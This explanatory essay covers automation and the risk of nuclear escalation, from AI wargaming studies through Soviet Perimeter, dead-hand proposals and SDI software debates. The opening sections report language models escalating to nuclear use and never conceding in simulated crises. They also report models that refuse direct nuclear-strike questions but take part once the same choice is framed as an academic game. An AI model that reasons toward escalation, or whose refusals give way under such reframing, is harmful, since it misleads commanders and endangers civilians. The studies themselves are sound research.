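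The most detailed study so far is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose actions, which could differ from their announcements, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine were open-ended with a limit of 40 turns.

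At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
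|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline, which is the result most relevant to flash war. Its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and, in its written reasoning, interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

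A force that has watched an enemy's software behave cautiously for weeks could make the same mistake. The software might follow a different rule when time or ammunition runs low, and nobody outside would know until that happened. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. The change in GPT-5.2's win rate is also based on 12 games. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a contrast that large about 6 per cent of the time.

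Payne also added accidents to the games. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. If each move carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one accident in 20 moves is 88 per cent. Leaders might take weeks to make 20 moves, but automated forces could make them in minutes.

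A side reached all-out nuclear war three times in these games. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Those two cases are the closest the games came to a war that nobody chose, but the steps GPT-5.2 had chosen were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, so it had already escalated most of the way to all-out nuclear war.

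The rules of Payne's game partly explain the high level of violence. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won. Payne's best answer to this objection is that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

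League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a calmer result with different rules. Two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the AI players could write their own moves and set their own aims. They avoided war, including when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each case only a few times and couldn't tell whether the stated aim or the freedom to write moves explained the difference from Payne's results. They suggested running one model a few hundred times to find out. If the aim matters most, the calmer result is not very reassuring for military software, because an armed force would normally give its software an objective.

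Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training texts. Panda and Reddie also object more broadly that games between models produce data about models, so they cannot replace games that study how people decide.

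The models' choices are also sensitive to seemingly minor details. An earlier study cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of the prompt affected nine models' responses. Several refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in one setting is therefore weak evidence of what it would recommend in another.

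Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same simulated US-China crisis to 214 national-security experts and to language models. The experts and models agreed on much of the overall response, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models also simulated teams of players poorly. Their decisions barely changed when the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

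These experiments can show that a path to escalation exists, and researchers can use them to test the effect of changing one rule. They cannot estimate the probability of a real war, because there is no record of nuclear wars to check them against. Running more games with the same model helps less than it seems to, because each game repeats that model's biases. The experiments are also more informative about AI advisers to commanders than about the narrower software that controls a missile battery. Payne notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

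### Weapons take time to arrive

The main objection to the flash-war argument is that most weapons are slow. Software can decide in a tenth of a second, but the missile and the reply still take time to reach their targets. The table compares one round of attack at that decision time with one in which a person takes two minutes to decide. The distances and speeds are illustrative.

| Form of attack | Time to take effect | Round with a human decision | Round with software | How many times faster |
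|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile between continents | 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.1 |
| Anti-ship missile over 100 km | 5.6 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 1.4 |
| Small drone over 2 km | 40 seconds | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 4 |
| Laser that must stay on its target | 5 seconds | 125 seconds | 5 seconds | 25 |
| Cyberattack from access already gained | 0.1 seconds | 120 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 600 |

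Removing the person hardly changes the pace of a long-range missile war. Ammunition also limits escalation, because a ship can fire each missile only once and an American destroyer has only about 90 launch cells, whereas traders in 2010 could pass the same contract around indefinitely. Runaway exchanges like those in markets are therefore more likely in cyber operations, electronic jamming, directed energy such as lasers, and very short-range fighting.

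A war between automated forces could get out of control after only two or three decisions. Suppose two fleets are 100 kilometres apart and one fires by mistake. The other fleet's software detects the launch and fires every missile it calculates the attack would destroy, and the first fleet's software does the same. Both fleets could empty their launchers several minutes before the first missile landed, leaving their commanders little to decide in that time unless they could abort missiles in flight.

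Distance protects against a flash war only if forces use the time it provides. A ship has most of an incoming missile's flight to identify it if the ship's software must wait until the missile is close, but not if the ship fires on first detection. Distance also doesn't help the forces that Altmann and Sauer worried about most, which are already next to each other when the crisis begins.

### Automated cyber response

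If two automated cyber defences only block each other's traffic, the connection is cut and the exchange ends. The danger grows if a response reaches into somebody else's network. In a 2014 interview with *Wired*, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden described a US National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind, which was meant to detect and block foreign cyberattacks automatically and could also strike back without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries, so a counterattack might hit an innocent party.

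A third party could exploit automated retaliation to start a conflict between two states. James Johnson, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a fictional scenario in which a group attacks two rival states at the same time and makes each attack look like the other state's work. If both states retaliate automatically, each soon has real evidence of an attack by the other. The scenario assumes that both states quickly blame the obvious suspect, which they are more likely to do in a crisis.

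Malware can also spread beyond its target. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which the United States and its allies attributed to the Russian military, began with Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world without anyone having to approve each new infection. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The attack did not lead to a military exchange, and the United States publicly responded with sanctions and indictments.

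People seem to treat cyberattacks as less of a reason for war than physical attacks. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told The Record that players respond completely differently to the two. A very fast exchange of cyberattacks might therefore not lead to physical fighting, or might at least give leaders time to resolve it. This is less likely if the networks under attack include those that warn of a nuclear strike.

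### How a fast exchange could reach nuclear forces

Many radars, communications links and command posts, and some satellites, serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which specialists call entanglement. Laird imagines a Russian invasion of the Baltics around 2030, in which NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive the invaders out. NATO intends a conventional campaign, but Moscow may see the start of an effort to disable the networks its nuclear forces depend on, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can. Laird takes the argument from the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, and it is close to the one Posen made about NATO and the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

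Automation could add to the risk of unintended escalation by speeding up the choice of targets. A planning staff that works through a list over several days may include someone who knows that a certain radar also watches for nuclear missiles. Software that ranks targets by their value to air defence would put the same radar near the top, unless its designers had excluded that radar. A commander who approves hundreds of targets in an hour is unlikely to notice that one of them is also part of a nuclear warning system.

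Losing such a radar also makes the remaining warning system less trustworthy. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, going from two independent sensors to one would raise the share of alarms that are false from about one in 10,000 to one in eleven, just when leaders most expect a real attack.

An intruder in a missile-warning system might escalate a crisis without destroying anything. Ariga's *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (2026) describes how a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would pass through automated processing, sensor-fusion software, data links and command networks before it reached a person. Each stage speeds up the warning but gives an intruder another place to interfere. A government that found an intruder in these systems would have to guess whether the aim was to spy, to prepare for a conventional war or to prevent nuclear retaliation.

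Altmann and Sauer suggest that small drones could damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces rely on. An attacker might have little confidence that this would disarm its enemy, but the enemy would still have to worry about it. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that specialists are most troubled by how hard it is becoming to separate decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation from conventional ones.

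None of these steps involves launching a nuclear weapon. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand that decision to a machine, and that the danger lies in how arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed affect the people who make it. In 2016, a false report provoked a nuclear-armed government without any automated weapons being involved. A website invented an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, and according to Johnson, Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry said the report was false, and the episode ended there.

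*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 paper by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, provides the best evidence on how people react to attacks on nuclear command. It reports a wargame with 580 players in which some teams learned that their nuclear command systems might be vulnerable to cyberattack, and some had the means to attack the enemy's. Fear of being vulnerable did not lead players to strike first with nuclear weapons, which counts against the simplest version of the entanglement argument. Players who trusted their own cyber weapons waged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable players tended to delegate launch authority in advance or automate more of their nuclear response, which would leave fewer people to question a false alarm.

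## Can automated response make a crisis more stable?

The wargame players who automated their nuclear response had an understandable motive. If a government fears that a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation, it has a strong reason to launch on the first warning. A machine that guarantees retaliation removes much of that reason. The case for automation is strongest when the machine acts only after nuclear weapons have exploded, and much weaker when it acts on data from warning sensors. The same technology can also make an aggressor's threats more frightening.

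### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how this would change after an alarm. The duty officer at the General Staff would connect the country's leaders in a conference call. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would decide whether to retaliate only after receiving that proof.

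Perimeter dealt with the possibility that nuclear explosions had killed the country's leaders. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book on Russia's nuclear weapons, a backup command post could order retaliation if the leader had authorised it in advance, the post's equipment confirmed that it had lost contact with the leader, and seismic and other detectors registered nuclear explosions inside the country. Rockets would then broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch without any action by their crews.

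The Soviet Union rehearsed the last part of this chain on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993) reconstructed the exercise in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. From a mock war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent an activation message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and they looked like an unremarkable test.

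Accounts conflict on whether a person had to make the final decision. Blair described a small team carrying out mechanical procedures while everything else ran automatically. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, said in a 1992 interview that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would set the system off without anyone pushing a button, although it was switched on only in a crisis. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes that interview and one with Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the trigger. Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice.

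The evidence favours Surikov. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode during a crisis and telling the adversary they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. The 1984 exercise does not contradict this, because it showed that a rocket could relay a launch order but not what would have triggered the rocket's launch. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of a 2009 *Wired* article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, the last decision lay with one man in a hidden bunker. These accounts are not fully independent, because Podvig, the 2001 chapter and Thompson all drew on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the rocket forces.

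The 2001 chapter also describes an earlier plan. Once a leader had activated the system, it would have launched the command rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The leader could have cancelled the launch after a false alarm, and an enemy could not have prevented retaliation by killing the leader. But the system would have fired by default, as the Patriot launchers did in 2003, and Soviet planners rejected it partly because there might have been nobody able to stop it.

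### The case for a guaranteed reply

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two of Thompson's sources, said the Soviets built Perimeter to deter themselves. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying the point was "to cool down all these hotheads" who might want to launch too soon.

Suppose a warning system reports missiles fifteen minutes away. A leader who expects the attack to kill everyone who could order a reply has to launch now or accept that there may be no retaliation. With Perimeter, the leader can switch it on and wait. If nothing lands, somebody switches it off and no one has fired. If missiles do land, the retaliation goes ahead without the leader. In the payoff model, this lowers the loss from striking second, so it takes stronger evidence of an attack to justify striking first.

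Perimeter guaranteed only that the launch order would be sent, so the argument that it made a crisis more stable also depends on enough missiles surviving to carry out the order. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces were not under pressure to use their weapons before losing them.

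Other insiders remembered less confidence. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet position was basically to preempt, because well-informed leaders did not believe that their missiles, communications and control systems could survive an attack. Korobushin said that the forces had prepared to launch while American missiles were still in flight, and that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. If either was right, Perimeter did not remove the pressure to act early. The claim that it restrained anyone rests mostly on the word of people who knew the system, and nobody has shown that it changed a decision in a crisis.

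A guaranteed reply also doesn't remove a leader's incentive to strike first to limit damage to their own country. Surikov accused the Americans of planning such a strike, because their own analysts had found that destroying Soviet missiles before launch would greatly reduce American losses. The interviewer, John Hines, acknowledged that the United States had done this analysis.

Perimeter apparently still exists. Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was in place but on lower alert. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates part of a later interview with Viktor Yesin, who ran the main staff of Russia's missile forces in the mid-1990s. It reports that Russia had modernised the system, but Yesin also said that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of preemption if the United States put missiles in Europe. Since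 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are incoming. Podvig thinks this may be partly a way of keeping attackers uncertain. Either way, Russia has kept the option of launching on warning despite having Perimeter.

### Mistakes, secrecy and a matching system

Requiring both a broken link and nuclear explosions makes a false launch much less likely, as the two-sensor rule reduces false alarms. Even if both faults occurred together, they could cause a launch only while the system was on.

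However, a single real bomb in the capital could meet both conditions, whether it came from an enemy, a terrorist or an accident. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one explosion, presumably treating it as accidental. An officer in a bunker could make the same judgement, though not very well with so little information. An automatic system would need a rule, written in peacetime, for how many explosions count as an attack.

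Secrecy undermines the argument that Perimeter deterred an attack, because an enemy who does not know about a system has no reason to fear it. Moscow never tried to explain its command procedures to Washington. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives two reasons for the silence besides general Soviet secrecy. The Soviets worried that the Americans could disable a system they knew about, and they had built it partly to restrain themselves. Perimeter could serve that purpose in secret, since only Soviet leaders and commanders had to know about it. Notifying the adversary, an idea from the 1980s, would have helped with deterrence.

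The United States had something similar. Blair wrote that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements ran from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, so for some years both countries had such systems. Neither system could trigger the other until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The risk is greater after that point. If both capitals are out of contact, a surviving leader who wants a ceasefire may be unable to reach the people or machines still sending launch orders, and the problem is worse if a system treats lost contact as a sign that the leader is dead.

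### An American dead hand?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should have its own automated response system. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains the reasoning behind such proposals. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so an attack might destroy the command system before the president could give an order, or rush the president into a bad one. If retaliation were certain even then, an enemy would gain little by attacking.

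According to Schwartz and Horowitz, nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in taking people out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Critics point to software failures such as the flight-control failures behind the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. A system that learned from data would also be harder to inspect than one that followed written rules. An intruder might trigger the system to start a war or secretly disable it before an attack. A government that relied on a disabled system would be more vulnerable than if it had never relied on one.

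Whether automated response makes a crisis more stable depends largely on what triggers it. A system that responded only after nuclear explosions would not rely on warning, so shorter warning times would matter little. It would need sensors and communications that could survive an attack, and a person in a protected place could make the final decision, as most accounts say was the case with Perimeter. American submarines already make it likely that a large force would survive, so the remaining problem is getting an order to them. More backup command posts and communication channels would help with that without automating the decision.

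If the system instead acted on satellite and radar data, it would be much faster, but leaders would no longer be able to wait, which is the main advantage of a guaranteed reply. It would also be exposed to every fault that duty officers caught in 1979 and 1980. A rule requiring radar confirmation would have stopped the faulty-chip alarm of June 1980, but a rule meant to respond before the first submarine missile landed might not have had time to wait for radar. If Russia had a similar system, one false alarm could lead to two launches, and the second would be a correct response to a real attack.

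### Does confidence reduce the temptation to automate?

Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces look weaker than America's, and it has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers that could carry them. Its planned Poseidon resembles a giant nuclear torpedo that could wait near an enemy's coast. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation even more tempting.

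The wargame results fit this pattern, since the players who automated were those who felt vulnerable. But history also suggests that a state needs confidence in more than its weapons. Soviet planners expected enough launchers to survive and still feared that an attack would kill the leadership or cut its communications, which is the problem Perimeter addressed. The United States had many submarines at sea but still kept advance delegation and the option to launch on warning. Horowitz presents the claim as a general tendency, other things equal, and says only the coming years can test it.

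If the claim is right, AI could undermine stability by making governments doubt that their forces would survive. The main worry is that those forces could be tracked. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, and software could combine their pictures with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines on their way to patrol. Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research programme, sought to train software to track submarines better than people can.

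Horowitz is sceptical that this would make a disarming strike practical. The defender would be trying to hide its forces, and an attacker would have to find all the launchers at the same time across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating, and watching even the routes of the British or Chinese submarines would take a very large number of sensors.

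In the 30 minutes a land-based missile takes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres from its last known position. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a rule of thumb that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys ordinary buildings within about 1.9 kilometres. If the launcher were as fragile as those buildings and could drive in any direction, an attacker would need at least 116 warheads to cover the whole area. If the warheads arrived after ten minutes, the number would fall to 13, and after one minute a single warhead would be enough. Roads would limit where the launcher could go, so the real figures would be lower. Better image recognition would therefore help an attacker much less than a weapon that was already nearby or could change course in flight.

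An attacker also has to succeed almost every time. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it has a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20 in a small force and almost no chance of destroying all 100 in a larger one. If the chance per launcher is 99 per cent, those figures rise to 82 per cent for 20 launchers and 37 per cent for 100. Better tracking could therefore threaten a small nuclear power long before it threatened Russia or the United States, and Horowitz expects small nuclear powers in particular to find automation tempting.

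Horowitz's scepticism also depends on slow progress in AI, batteries, electronics and communications, and the article says the risk would grow if these advanced faster than most experts assume. AI has advanced quickly since then, but the physical limits on underwater sensors have probably eased much less. Even so, a state that merely suspects its rival can follow its submarines may start looking for a faster way to retaliate.

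### Threats that leave no room for bargaining

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Automation might solve this problem for the side making the threat. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in *Delegating Destruction*, says that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Perimeter used this idea to defend a country that had already suffered a nuclear attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an aggressor could use the same idea to protect territory it had seized.

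Three survey experiments in the United Kingdom tested the idea. The scenario is set in 2030, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

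In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one version. The second used about 1,060 people and left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. In the third, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
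|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Up 12 points | Up | No clear change (about 39% in both) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down 9 points |
| Expected risk of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 per cent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. The automated threat also did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, so the political backlash against the aggressor was smaller than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected. They suggest that opinion was already so hostile to Russia that it could not become much more so.

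Members of the public reliably found the automated threat more believable, but the evidence that it made them back down is weaker. MPs did not find it more believable but were still less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The MPs also saw both versions of the threat, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to defend an ally. The experiments give some reason to think automated threats can intimidate people, though the effect is modest.

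Automating a nuclear threat could deter slightly more often but make nuclear war much more likely. Suppose, using invented starting figures, that NATO would cross the line 50 per cent of the time if Putin kept the decision to fire and 41 per cent of the time if a machine held it, matching the nine-point drop among MPs. If Putin would fire in one case in ten and the machine would always fire, automation would raise the chance of nuclear use from 5 to 41 per cent. The aggressor would get its way nine more times in a hundred and face nuclear war 36 more times. Automation would lower the chance of nuclear use only if Putin was already willing to carry out more than 82 per cent of such threats.

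False alarms add to that risk, more than they do with Perimeter, because the survey's trigger is a conventional operation that sensors could easily misread. A patrol near the border or a stray radar track might be enough to cause a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this danger could help the aggressor, since a target that fears an accident has another reason to retreat.

Keeping the system secret would defeat its purpose, because the target has to believe that the machine is on. In the survey's scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed that it was. In a real crisis, they might not be able to tell whether software was connected to the missiles or whether somebody could still override it. Schwartz and Horowitz think even partial belief could make a threat more credible. A government could then bluff by claiming to have a system it never built, but a rival that had seen one such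 bluff would be more likely to test the next threat, even if it was real.

The tactic also works only if the other side can still back down. If NATO had already promised that automated forces would strike any invader of Estonia, Russia's automated threat could not deter the strike. The first Russian tank to cross the border would start a sequence ending in a nuclear launch, unless someone on either side could still stop it.

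An aggressor that can override its automated response weakens its threat if the target finds out. Leaders also want to control escalation, which makes them less likely to build a system with no override. A leader relying on a hidden override to keep both credibility and control would have to use it within minutes, while sensors were reporting an attack, and trust that the order to stop would get through.

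## What did the space-weapons debates show about automated defence?

A defence that shoots down missiles just after launch has to fire almost automatically, because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. People keep control mainly by deciding when to switch the system on and what rules it follows. In the 1980s American computer scientists argued over whether anyone could trust the software for such a defence, since nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. Better software and AI have answered some of those doubts, but they have done little to reduce the separate risk that each side may want to shoot first because armed satellites are valuable and exposed. The United States now plans to put interceptors in orbit under its Golden Dome programme.

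### The first few minutes of flight

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to attack Soviet missiles at every stage of their flight. Its managers appointed the Eastport Study Group to examine the computing, and the group described the timing in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985).

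The boost phase, while the engines burn, lasts several minutes. During this phase the missile is large, fragile and so hot that satellites can easily find it. Afterwards it releases about ten warheads, perhaps with many decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last phase, when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, may last 40 seconds. Defenders who destroy the missile during boost don't have to tell warheads from decoys later, but their weapon usually has to be in orbit already to reach the missile in time.

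Satellites do not stay above the missile fields, however. The Eastport panel assumed that each armed satellite could reach targets up to 2,000 kilometres away, and so cover about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If every missile came from one place, only 2.5 per cent of the defending force could fire at them during boost. If they came from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, about 10 per cent could.

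Waiting for a person to decide makes this worse. Suppose an interceptor flies at 6 kilometres a second and must hit a missile before the missile's engines burn out. If the engines burn for 180 seconds and it takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and decide to fire, the interceptor has 150 seconds and can reach 900 kilometres. The table shows how many evenly spread interceptors the defender would need in orbit to keep one within reach of a launch site.

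| Delay before firing | Engines burn for 180 seconds | Engines burn for 130 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 200 | 450 |
| 60 seconds | 310 | 920 |
| 90 seconds | 560 | 2,800 |

Allowing an extra minute for a human decision nearly triples the fleet in the first case and multiplies it by six in the second. The speed is hypothetical, but the shorter burn time is realistic. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, warned in 1988 that engines burning for 120 to 140 seconds would greatly reduce the value of such interceptors.

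OTA thought a person could still put the system on alert, release its weapons, switch to backup software if it was obviously malfunctioning, or choose tactics for the last phase after seeing the results of the earlier ones. But the operator would have a few minutes at most to release the weapons, and probably no time to consult a superior. The release might cover thousands of interceptors, so nobody could approve them one by one. OTA therefore expected the defence to run almost completely automatically once it was on alert.

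One of OTA's hypothetical rules had the computers fire on detecting a fourth missile, if at least three had launched within a minute. Under that rule, they would not have fired at the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, or at an attack with three missiles. A defence against small attacks has to respond to the first launch or two, so it can't use a high threshold to guard against false alarms. A mistake might also do more than waste an interceptor, because the target could be another country's satellite launch or a rocket with people on board.

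### Why David Parnas resigned

David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from the SDI computing panel on 28 June 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that he was the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to have quit. He did not object to military work, having consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he sent with his resignation letter.

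His argument begins with the difference between software and most other engineering. In a system that varies smoothly, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers who test a few loads can infer how it will behave under the loads in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states. A trivial difference in the input can lead it down a path nobody has tried, and testers can cover only a tiny fraction of the paths.

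In practice, programs become reliable because people use them, find the errors and correct them. Parnas described programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and notes on debugging left on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. The first real battle of a missile defence would be over before anyone could correct the errors it revealed.

The designers would also have to write the software without knowing which sensors and communication links would survive or how many targets would arrive at once. They could not be sure how Soviet warheads and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change them on the day of an attack. Parnas had seen software cope with partial failure only where the likely failures were rare, unrelated and familiar from experience, and where the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

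Parnas then went through the proposed remedies. Mathematicians could prove some programs correct, but the ones he had seen were well under 500 lines long. The larger problem was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an unknown attack. Software that generated programs from specifications had the same problem. The AI of the time often copied rules of thumb from human experts, which made its behaviour hard to predict, and no human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Better working methods helped, but slowly. In 1977 Navy managers had asked him to rebuild an existing program using the best academic methods. They expected it to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985.

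Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the SDI software would work. That is a strong objection to Reagan's goal, because a country that gives up nuclear deterrence for a shield has to be nearly certain that the shield will work. It is a weaker objection to a defence that only has to make the outcome of an attack less predictable, since that defence can fail fairly often and still be useful.

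### The Eastport panel's reply

Parnas's critics told the Los Angeles Times that he had judged the concept too hastily, while it was still undeveloped. The rest of the panel finished its report that December and concluded that the software was feasible. It had set an easier goal because it didn't expect early deployments to give a near-perfect defence.

The panel agreed with Parnas more than its conclusion suggests. It considered battle management the programme's most important problem and thought that software faced "inflexible limits" on its complexity and reliability. It criticised contractors who had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an extra making up less than 5 per cent of the cost.

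The panel's solution was to design a defence that needed simpler software. The contractors had followed an earlier study whose ideal was a central file tracking every object in space. The panel preferred small groups of satellites that could fight on local information, with groups changing members as the satellites' orbits carried them past one another. Only overall command and the general picture of the battle would stay central. Unlike a bank, whose accounts are wrong if one payment is missing, a missile defence can lose track of a target or fire at it twice and keep working. The panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

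Loosely connected groups would also be easier to test. The panel pointed out that nobody had ever tested the whole American nuclear force at once, either. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about four-fifths of those missiles to work in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The same inference would work for satellites that fought separately. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a Heritage Foundation paper supporting SDI, similarly argued that many small computers with separate software packages were less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one unified program.

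Separate computers do not fail independently if they run the same software. Suppose each of 100 satellites has its own random 20 per cent chance of failing. About 80 will work, and fewer than 70 only very rarely. If instead all the failures come from one shared flaw, which a particular kind of decoy exposes in a fifth of possible battles, then all 100 work in four battles out of five and none work in the other. An average of 80 satellites work in both cases. Separate teams could write different programs for different groups of satellites, which would cost more, but none of the teams would know about a decoy that the enemy had kept secret.

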